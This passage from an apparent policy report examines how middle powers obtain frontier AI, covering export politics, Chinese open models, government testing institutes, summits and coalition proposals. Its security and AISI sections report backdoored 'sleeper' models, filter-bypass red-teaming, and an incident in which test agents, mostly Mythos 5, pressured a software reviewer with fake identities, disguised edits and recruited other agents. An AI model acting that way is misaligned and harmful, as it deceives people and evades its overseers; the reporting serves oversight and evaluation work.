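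A wider group of 35 economies signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* in Washington in late June, while Anthropic's Fable was still unavailable under the American export order. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, want to cooperate on energy, minerals, chips and computing, and hope to export AI systems together. The statement covers open and closed models if they are "trusted", a term it does not define. It contains no commitment to keep supplying anyone.

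In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, and they ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" (TechCentral). Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter, or whether it would send it in that form. The immediate cause was Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and a new Chinese-led organisation. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan disputed that they had to choose (bne IntelliNews (2026)).

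Brookings points out that the draft never names China. American officials could use the same wording against a project involving only US allies, such as a shared Japanese and European model. That should worry Japan and the EU more than the ban on joining Chinese bodies, since they had little interest in doing so.

In November, ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer and misuse of AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

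### What China offers and asks

China mainly offers good models that anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked in the top three on one independent index in August and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026).

China's diplomatic offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Chatham House describes all the founders, which include Indonesia, Brazil and Russia, as countries of the Global South. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries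 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Even if only the founders shared these places, each would get about 34 a year. WAICO has little to offer South Korea or Britain, so for them the Chinese option is almost entirely its AI models.

Chinese AI is becoming a less certain option. In July, Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's best models (Fortune (2026)). On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access over the internet (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)).

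Chinese export controls that restrict open weights more than online services are a poor fit for a country that wants a fallback, because it needs stored weights more than an online service that others can switch off. The controls may be mild. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public that same month (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)). But officials could use the registration step to stop the next release.

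In July 2025 Leicht argued in AI Frontiers that how neutral a middle power can stay depends on what the great powers are competing for. It would have to pick a patron if both locked up their best models for military reasons, but could trade with both if they mainly wanted to sell. He thought the hardest case would be if the United States restricted its models while China gave cheaper ones away. By late 2026 both governments were promoting their AI abroad while reserving the right to withhold it. A middle power that commits fully to either country is therefore relying on a policy that is still unsettled.

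### Hedging at each layer of the stack

American allies have almost no option to use Chinese AI chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Chinese chipmakers also struggle to meet demand at home.

Chinese cloud services are easier to obtain. Alibaba, for example, rents out computing power from data centres in Tokyo, Seoul and London, but customers there rely on a company that must obey Chinese law. Governments have been strict about Chinese applications on official devices. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in early 2025, although private companies in both places could still download its models.

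Middle powers can hedge most easily with models, because storing a set of weights costs very little and doesn't require giving up an American supplier. The usual result is a Chinese model running on Nvidia chips, and whoever runs it will still need China for a better model and the United States for more chips.

### How good is the Chinese fallback?

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026)). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of an Anthropic model from February.

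The gap varies widely by task. GLM-5.2 answered 91 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But on a test that CAISI had kept private, in which models rewrote software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, Opus 4.8 61 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. Developers may have trained on published tests, intentionally or not, so the private test is probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

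In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated break-in to a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers in Seoul or London cannot do that, so the practical gap for defenders without special access may be smaller than these scores suggest.

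Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks was shrinking during 2026, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). A Chinese fallback would serve most offices and hospitals well, but a cyber agency would immediately notice the loss of its American models.

### Security objections

Running a downloaded model on domestic computers keeps data away from the model's developer, but doesn't prove that the model is safe. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a developer could train a model to write secure code normally but insert flaws when given a particular trigger, and that standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously flawed code when a request mentioned subjects politically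 sensitive in China. Such flaws put users at risk whether or not they are deliberate, and CrowdStrike thought they were more likely to be a side effect of training than sabotage.

American testers have also criticised DeepSeek's models for censorship and weak security (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Some of this is improving, as none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. But newly designed attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American models.

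GLM-5.2 also answers more sensitive biology questions than American models, and anyone who runs it can remove its remaining safeguards. This is a serious objection to publishing such models but a weaker reason for a hospital to avoid them, because a terrorist can download the weights whether or not the hospital uses them.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so allies have reason to want their own tests. A former State Department official who favours restrictions on Chinese models writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a separate British assessment. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), also in Just Security, opposes that position and proposes that every model pass the same safety tests before sale, wherever it came from. Common tests are a better approach for a middle power than restrictions on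 Chinese models, because they also deal with flaws in American models and give its testers a reason to learn how both American and Chinese models work. However, no test can rule out a hidden trigger, so it makes sense to keep Chinese models out of weapons and power-grid controls.

### Singapore's mixed strategy

Singapore has close ties to both the United States and China. American warships use its naval base, and China is its largest trading partner. Singapore has announced several AI measures that do not require its own frontier model. Its National AI Strategy 2.0, from December 2023, aims to triple the number of AI specialists to 15,000 and spread AI through the economy. The government followed it with more than S$1 billion (about US$750 million) over five years for computing, skills and industry. In February 2026 prime minister Lawrence Wong announced that he would chair a National AI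 Council to direct work in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care.

SEA-LION, the regional language project, shows that hedging between American and Chinese models can be cheap. Its developers at AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first version from scratch in 2023 and then began adapting foreign models. In August 2025 they released a version based on Google's Gemma, and in November another based on Alibaba's Qwen, which they had trained further on South-East Asian text. If Google or Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the developers could continue with the other company's models. The programme that funds this work began with S$70 million, less than a hundredth of the maximum that Japan may spend on Noetra, though Noetra is meant to build much more.

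Singapore has had more difficulty with chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited Singapore's imports of AI chips while exempting Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before the limits took effect. American officials also suspected that companies were sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore. Customers with Singaporean billing addresses provided about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but Nvidia said that less than 2 per cent came from goods shipped there. Much of the difference arises because multinationals routinely have purchases billed in Singapore and shipped elsewhere. But in February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted chips.

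That month a Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that the country had no legal duty to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to be open about their dealings. By November 2026 Singapore had signed both Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration. It now seems to lean towards the United States, as a partner in hardware, while keeping Chinese software as an option.

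Japan, a US treaty ally, has gone further on hardware. It restricts its own exports of chipmaking equipment, and its foreign ministry describes Pax Silica as cooperation among "like-minded countries" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026)). Yet the alliance has not ruled out using Chinese models. The Japanese company ABEJA adapted China's Qwen for the Japanese language with support from METI's GENIAC programme. The alliance also exposes Japan to Chinese pressure. In January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes after prime minister Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan.

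### Can swing states mediate?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that countries like Singapore can help set the rules for AI as well as protect themselves. It calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and some freedom to choose their partners. In Tran's account, it is hard to see why an AI model behaves as it does, and rival governments cannot check each other's models directly, so they have to rely on audits, certificates and records of how developers work. A country that both sides trust could design and run these checks, which would give it influence over the rules.

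Her best case is Singapore, which published a widely used framework for governing AI in 2019 and has kept it compatible with several countries' standards. But she gives no example of the American and Chinese governments accepting a Singaporean certificate for a frontier model, or changing a policy because Singapore mediated. She also says she is not offering a full causal theory and that three cases are only a first exploration.

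South Korea is a weaker example. Tran credits its delaying tactics with winning American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China, and a place in the top tier of the Biden administration's chip rule. The waivers were valuable, but American officials could withdraw them, and the chip rule never took full effect.

Mediation also requires both sides to want a mediator. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 without a swing state mediating, and the State Department's draft letter would penalise the dual membership that a mediator might find useful. Singapore has had more success with scientists. In 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, including some from frontier developers, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research that no developer was required to follow.

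## Do safety institutes, summits and national rules influence frontier developers?

Britain has closer contact with frontier developers than any other middle power. American companies let its AI Security Institute (AISI) test new models before release, and have changed some safeguards after it found flaws. But this arrangement is voluntary, and a White House request interrupted it in September 2026.

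### How AISI gets and tests models

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech.

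By June 2026 AISI had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its senior scientists had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing such people into government on lower salaries than private companies pay.

Developers give AISI early access to their models under voluntary agreements. AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can measure what the model itself can do. It tests cyberattack abilities in two ways. Some tasks, set at four levels of difficulty, each test a particular skill. Others take place in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI also tests whether a model could copy itself, manipulate people or evade attempts to control it. In human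 uplift studies, testers compare what people can do with and without a model's help. Testers also try to get past the model's safeguards, which is known as red-teaming.

AISI then tells the developer what it found. It cannot delay a release or order a change.

### What have developers changed?

The best-documented changes are those that developers have reported themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic described how British and American government testers had attacked the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. The testers found a way to encode harmful requests that got past the filters on almost any subject. Anthropic said it had redesigned its safeguards to block the whole class of attack, because a patch for this one technique would not have stopped similar ones.

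The same month, OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of these reports led OpenAI to fix the products, retrain its filters or change how it enforced its rules.

These are useful improvements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But both companies benefit from looking cooperative, and neither said that it had cancelled a model or changed its training plans. Developers already have good reasons to repair a faulty filter. Persuading one to give up a profitable capability would be much harder, and there is no public case of AISI doing so.

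### Kimi K3 and the July incident

UK AISI's work in July 2026 is good evidence of its skill. On 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the Chinese model Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so the assessment gave defenders a few days' warning.

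The testers acknowledged limits to these results. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. Their simulated company network also had no defenders to notice an intruder. Governments learned a good deal about the model from the assessment, but nobody could use it to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

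Five days later AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions, which occurred in ten of the 122 runs it had carried out with seven models to compare two cyber ranges.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the human reviewer and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

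Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

AISI noticed the behaviour when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls,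 and plans an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

The institute deserves credit for finding and publishing its own mistake. But the incident weakens the assumption that testing is harmless, especially if a dozen countries with less experienced staff want to run the same models without safeguards.

It also gave researchers unusually good evidence about Mythos 5. AISI replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether their behaviour had really improved.

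### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

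The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access and conclude that AISI can no longer take access for granted.

AISI's influence depends on its skill, the developers' goodwill and the US government's position. Companies have a reason to cooperate because AISI's testers find flaws that the companies' own staff have missed, and goodwill gets AISI early access. Skill and goodwill were not enough once the White House objected, even though it made a request and did not issue an order.

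A British law requiring tests before a model went on sale would have made it harder for the companies to agree to the American government's request. But they could have responded by releasing their models later in Britain, and the American government could have turned its request into an export control, as it did with Fable in June. Legal power would help most with Google DeepMind, because British courts have jurisdiction over its London staff and offices.

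Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access to models. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including American ones, already use Inspect, its free testing software. They want AISI to develop Inspect into an industry standard and set requirements for British testing companies, which the national accreditation service could certify. They also propose research on how to verify what AI developers and agents have done. This would give Britain some say over what counts as good evidence that a model is safe, and a White House request could not easily remove that influence. But it would go beyond AISI's current role in security research, so ministers would have to widen its mandate.

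### Institutes in other middle powers

No other middle power has built anything on the same scale.

| Country | Start | Where it sits | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | State agency for information technology | Guides to testing and red-teaming |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Testing in several languages, research on safeguards |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute | Legal basis in the AI Basic Act |
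| Canada | November 2024 | Split between CIFAR and the National Research Council | Academic grants and government research |
| Australia | Early 2026 | Industry department | Advice to ministers and regulators |

Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, about a twelfth of AISI's annual budget. The government has since renamed it the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute and promised to expand it. According to Schwab and colleagues, the National Research Council has been recruiting people to test frontier models. An expert they interviewed said Canada's voluntary code for AI companies has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

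None of these institutes can punish a developer. South Korea's institute has a stronger legal basis than the others, but the science ministry holds the enforcement powers under the AI Basic Act. Singapore's government mostly publishes methods and lets companies decide whether to use them.

Japan also applies pressure through government purchasing. Its 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The guideline creates no legal duty and reaches only companies that want to sell to the state, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A small institute connected to a large public customer may therefore influence a supplier more than a bigger institute that can only make recommendations. However, a frontier developer could decide that selling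 to the Japanese state is not worth the trouble.

### The international network

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to connect their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

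The members have run joint tests to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same model. One exercise covered ten languages, because safeguards that work in English can fail in others. Another looked at agents, which are harder to test because small differences in tools or instructions can change what an agent does.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name fits the network's work, which is mostly on how to run tests and report the results. Agreement on these methods makes it easier for one country to trust another's findings, but it doesn't oblige any developer to submit a model, and the network has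 no power to act on a bad result.

### What the summits promised

Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also supported an international scientific report on these risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

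A smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that several of the companies had still not given the British institute early access to their models. By the end of that year the British and American institutes had published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

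The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do this. But they set their own limits and judged their own compliance.

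Most of the leading American developers had published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft, and several other companies had nothing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, but they had no way to penalise it.

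At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts gave more attention to investment and public benefit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. Britain, which had started the summits partly to bring the great powers together, refused to sign, as did the United States. Startups Magazine reports that the two countries cited concerns about national security and global governance.

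India's summit in Delhi in February 2026 won much broader support. More than 85 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. The declaration was entirely voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. Developers separately promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These promises are much less demanding than the Seoul commitments. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

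The summits gained signatories as their demands on developers became weaker. They were most useful to middle powers in 2023 and 2024, when the hosts could choose the subject, invite the companies and set a deadline. A host can still do this, but only if the American government lets its companies take part and those companies are willing to make commitments.

### The Hiroshima Process

Japan worked more slowly and less visibly through its 2023 presidency of the G7. That October, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks developers to test for risks throughout a model's life, report on its abilities and limits, protect its weights and help users recognise AI-generated content. Japan later recruited a wider group of supporting countries, which includes 16 of the 20 jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey.

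In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, invited companies to answer a detailed questionnaire about the code. In late April it published the first answers, from 20 organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Japanese companies. Readers can now compare what developers say they do, which was difficult before. The OECD does not verify the answers, and a company can stop answering at any time.

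### How much of the law is binding?

Schwab and colleagues examined the national rules behind these international promises. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 middle-power jurisdictions for measures on general-purpose AI. They looked for assessment of large-scale risks, testing of models, bans on dangerous uses or abilities, and duties to report serious incidents. They used AI models to help find most of the passages and checked each one against the original text.

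Researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22 per cent, were in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions.

Testing was the clearest example of activity without legal force. Of 136 testing provisions, six were binding. Ninety allowed organisations to assess themselves, while 30 provided for an independent tester. Most provisions named a type of test but did not define a failing result. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

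Britain had 44 provisions, more than any other non-EU country except Australia. The twelve binding ones all came from laws on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to undergo evaluation. But in their detailed findings they also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding evaluation duty that reaches developers. Under that article, companies offering high-impact AI must "endeavour" to have it checked beforehand. Since a company could try and fail without breaking the law, the main conclusion seems right.

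The EU's duty is stronger. Developers must test models that pose a "systemic risk", including by simulating attacks, and the AI Office can run its own evaluations and fine companies. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But developers can do the required testing themselves, and the AI Office has only just begun to apply these rules.

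The survey leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have secret arrangements with developers. Its categories come partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. It records what the documents require, so it misses informal pressure like Japan's unless an expert mentioned it.

### Can rules work without a frontier developer at home?

Leicht thinks middle powers' laws were never likely to constrain frontier development and may now do harm. He points to repeated delays in applying the EU's AI Act and to the political risk of enforcing it against American companies. He argues that foreign technology rules used to work partly because few people in Washington paid attention to them, whereas the American government now treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should instead regulate how people and companies use AI. Schwab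 and colleagues find that most middle powers already do this, with rules that apply mainly to online platforms, banks, public bodies and other users of AI.

The influence of one market's rules depends largely on whether a developer can comply with them without changing what it does elsewhere. When the EU passed its data protection law in 2016, many companies rebuilt their systems and then found it cheaper to use the new version everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's counterargument that AI rules are easier to confine to one region, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures on the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so a company that signs the code will probably apply those measures worldwide.

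A rule's effect outside its jurisdiction can depend on what it requires. A developer can comply with a requirement to publish a risk assessment in Europe without changing anything it does in California. A requirement to test before release whether a model can help with biological weapons is harder to confine to one market, because the developer will know the result before it sells the model anywhere.

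Schwab and colleagues also cite Hodes, who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises gradually become shared tests and standards, and customers and investors then come to expect them. The Seoul frameworks, which governments first promoted as a voluntary promise, give this idea some support. In September 2025, 16 months after the summit, California, where most of the leading developers are based, passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

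It is less clear how much credit Britain and South Korea deserve as hosts of the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, so the summit spread an existing idea to more companies. An American state, which has direct authority over those companies, later made the practice compulsory.

Differences between middle powers' laws also make it difficult for those laws to reinforce one another. South Korea's strictest duties apply only to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations that also meet two other conditions. A model trained with half that many operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would fall outside South Korea's strictest rules. In Britain and Japan, the amount of training would make no legal difference.

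## Could a coalition of middle powers build what none can build alone?

Middle powers have had little success in regulating frontier developers from outside, but several together might be able to own one. A training run costs the same however many people use the model, so member countries could split the cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies.

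The leading training run may cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Canada would have to pay all of that for a model of its own. If it split the cost with the European Union and Australia in proportion to the size of their economies, it would pay about 9 per cent, or $600 million. It would still pay the same amount for inference.

The same reasoning favours imports. A Canadian company that subscribes to an American model already shares the training cost with customers worldwide, who outnumber the members of any coalition. A coalition would do better than a national champion because it would spread costs more widely, but whether it would do better than an American supplier depends on how much its members would pay for control.

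### The Blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Yoshua Bengio, made the best-known case for pooling in their Blueprint of November 2025. They claim that a partnership would have five advantages:

- Members' existing and planned computers could together train a frontier model within a few years, although keeping up would take much more investment.
- Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
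- Members could share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it.
- A public project could bet on research directions that need less computing power.
- Industries that need reliable AI under their own control are a market that nobody serves well.

The talent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes people who left Europe or India for California decades ago, and the partnership would have to persuade many of them to move. It also measures citations, which are weak evidence of who can run a huge training programme.

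The Blueprint compares the partnership with three other ways to obtain advanced AI:

| Strategy | Is it competitive with the frontier? | Does it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly, with delays and possible restrictions | No | Cheap at first, with high continuing dependence |
| Adopt open models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
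| Back national champions | Only partly, because efforts are fragmented | Partly | No, each country duplicates the cost |
| Join a multinational partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes, through shared costs |

This comparison is a little unfair because it sets the known faults of three existing strategies against the intended results of a fourth that nobody has tried.

According to the Blueprint's chart, the G7 countries other than the United States together have 79,000 H100 equivalents, about a fourteenth of the American total. If each sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, together they would take about five weeks to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Schwab and colleagues' frontier threshold. But the machines are in six countries, have other users and could not work together as efficiently as one cluster.

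The chart also covers only about 8 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by Stanford's later estimate. It leaves out South Korea, Australia and most EU members, and it counts computers by the country they are in, so some of the 79,000 may belong to American companies. It is good evidence that the gap is wide, but it does not reliably show how much computing power a coalition could gather.

### The Moonshot

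Leicht published a much larger estimate in June 2026, days after Anthropic switched off Fable. The Blueprint's $6.6 billion and its $20.6 billion for a leading cluster in 2028 cover one training run and one machine. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht adds up four years of research, staff, infrastructure and politics, and arrives at roughly $500 billion:

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
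| About 3 million chips in secure data centres, using 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to households, industries and host regions to keep their support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computers and taking over public ones until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
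| Foreign AI agents to write code during the first 18 months | $3 billion |

He presents these figures as order-of-magnitude guesses, and some are rough even by that standard. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but their pay would total less than $5 billion over four years. The $25 billion for acquisitions may now be too low. He meant it to buy about half of the middle powers' AI companies, but after their autumn funding rounds it would buy either Mistral or Cohere, not both.

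If one Blackwell chip has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, 3 million Blackwells equal 7.5 million H100s, about 95 times the capacity the Blueprint's chart shows for the six G7 countries.

The members Leicht considers most likely are the EU, Canada and Australia. On 2025 figures, their combined output is about $25 trillion and they spend around $500 billion a year on defence. The project would cost $125 billion a year, equal to 0.5 per cent of their output or a quarter of their defence spending. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, those shares would fall to about 0.36 per cent and 18 per cent. Rich countries can afford this. Germany set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, to be spent over twelve years. But Canada's share in the smaller group would be about C$16 billion a year, ten times the most it may invest in Cohere in total.

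The project would work like a private company. About seven founders would choose the research and hire staff. Many of the staff would come from American frontier developers and bring those developers' methods. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company, but officials would stay out of technical decisions. The governments would own the shares and could not withdraw their money early. Leicht hopes the project will produce a first model, a few months behind the frontier, soon after the first data centres open, and a frontier model about two years after the launch.

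### American pressure and the coercion shield

The hardest part may be buying the chips. Leicht expects that a US government willing to restrict frontier models would also restrict the chips a foreign project needs to build its own. His answer is a "coercion shield", in which members would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and possibly memory if Washington stopped the chips. He also hopes Nvidia would lobby for the project, because it needs those supplies and wants more customers.

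But the memory would have to come from South Korea, and he doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. A coalition without them would be easier to assemble but less able to protect itself, because it would rely mostly on ASML for protection. Chipmakers could carry on for a while with their existing EUV machines, whereas an American ban would stop the coalition's chip deliveries at once.

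In his essay, Leicht argues that only a project of this size would give middle powers certainty if frontier AI became decisive and American access stayed unreliable. But he predicts that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because cautious governments won't risk $500 billion on what they see as speculation. He still supports access deals, adoption and foreign investment as the realistic course. The introduction to his interview with Reed can mislead readers on this point, because it presents him as wanting middle powers to build their own frontier models together.

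He also rejects cheaper versions. He argues that a project that aims for the frontier and misses becomes a subsidised fast follower, which is little help if the best models are secret and better than anything on sale. Abecassis and colleagues disagree, saying the investment "is not all-or-nothing" because even a failed attempt would leave skilled people, datasets and computers behind. Both are right about different goals, since what was left would be useful to hospitals and universities but would not replace a frontier model that Washington had withdrawn.

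The writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replied that middle powers should first pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to American models. This would save them $500 billion if it worked, and if it failed they could use the same alliance to build their own models. The writer concedes that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage, but suggests that a group could resist American retaliation better than one country.

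This is a sensible objection to treating the Moonshot as the only alternative to dependence. But the order matters, because Leicht's plan relies on the chokepoints to protect the project. If the coalition threatened to withhold supplies, backed down and then started building, American officials would already know that the threat was weak. Even a successful bargain would give members access to finished models without a say in their training.

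The value of these options depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) sort possible futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. They consider chokepoints useful in almost every scenario. A shared frontier model is worthwhile in far fewer, mainly those where the premium is large and a new developer can still catch up.

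### Brookings's modular sovereignty

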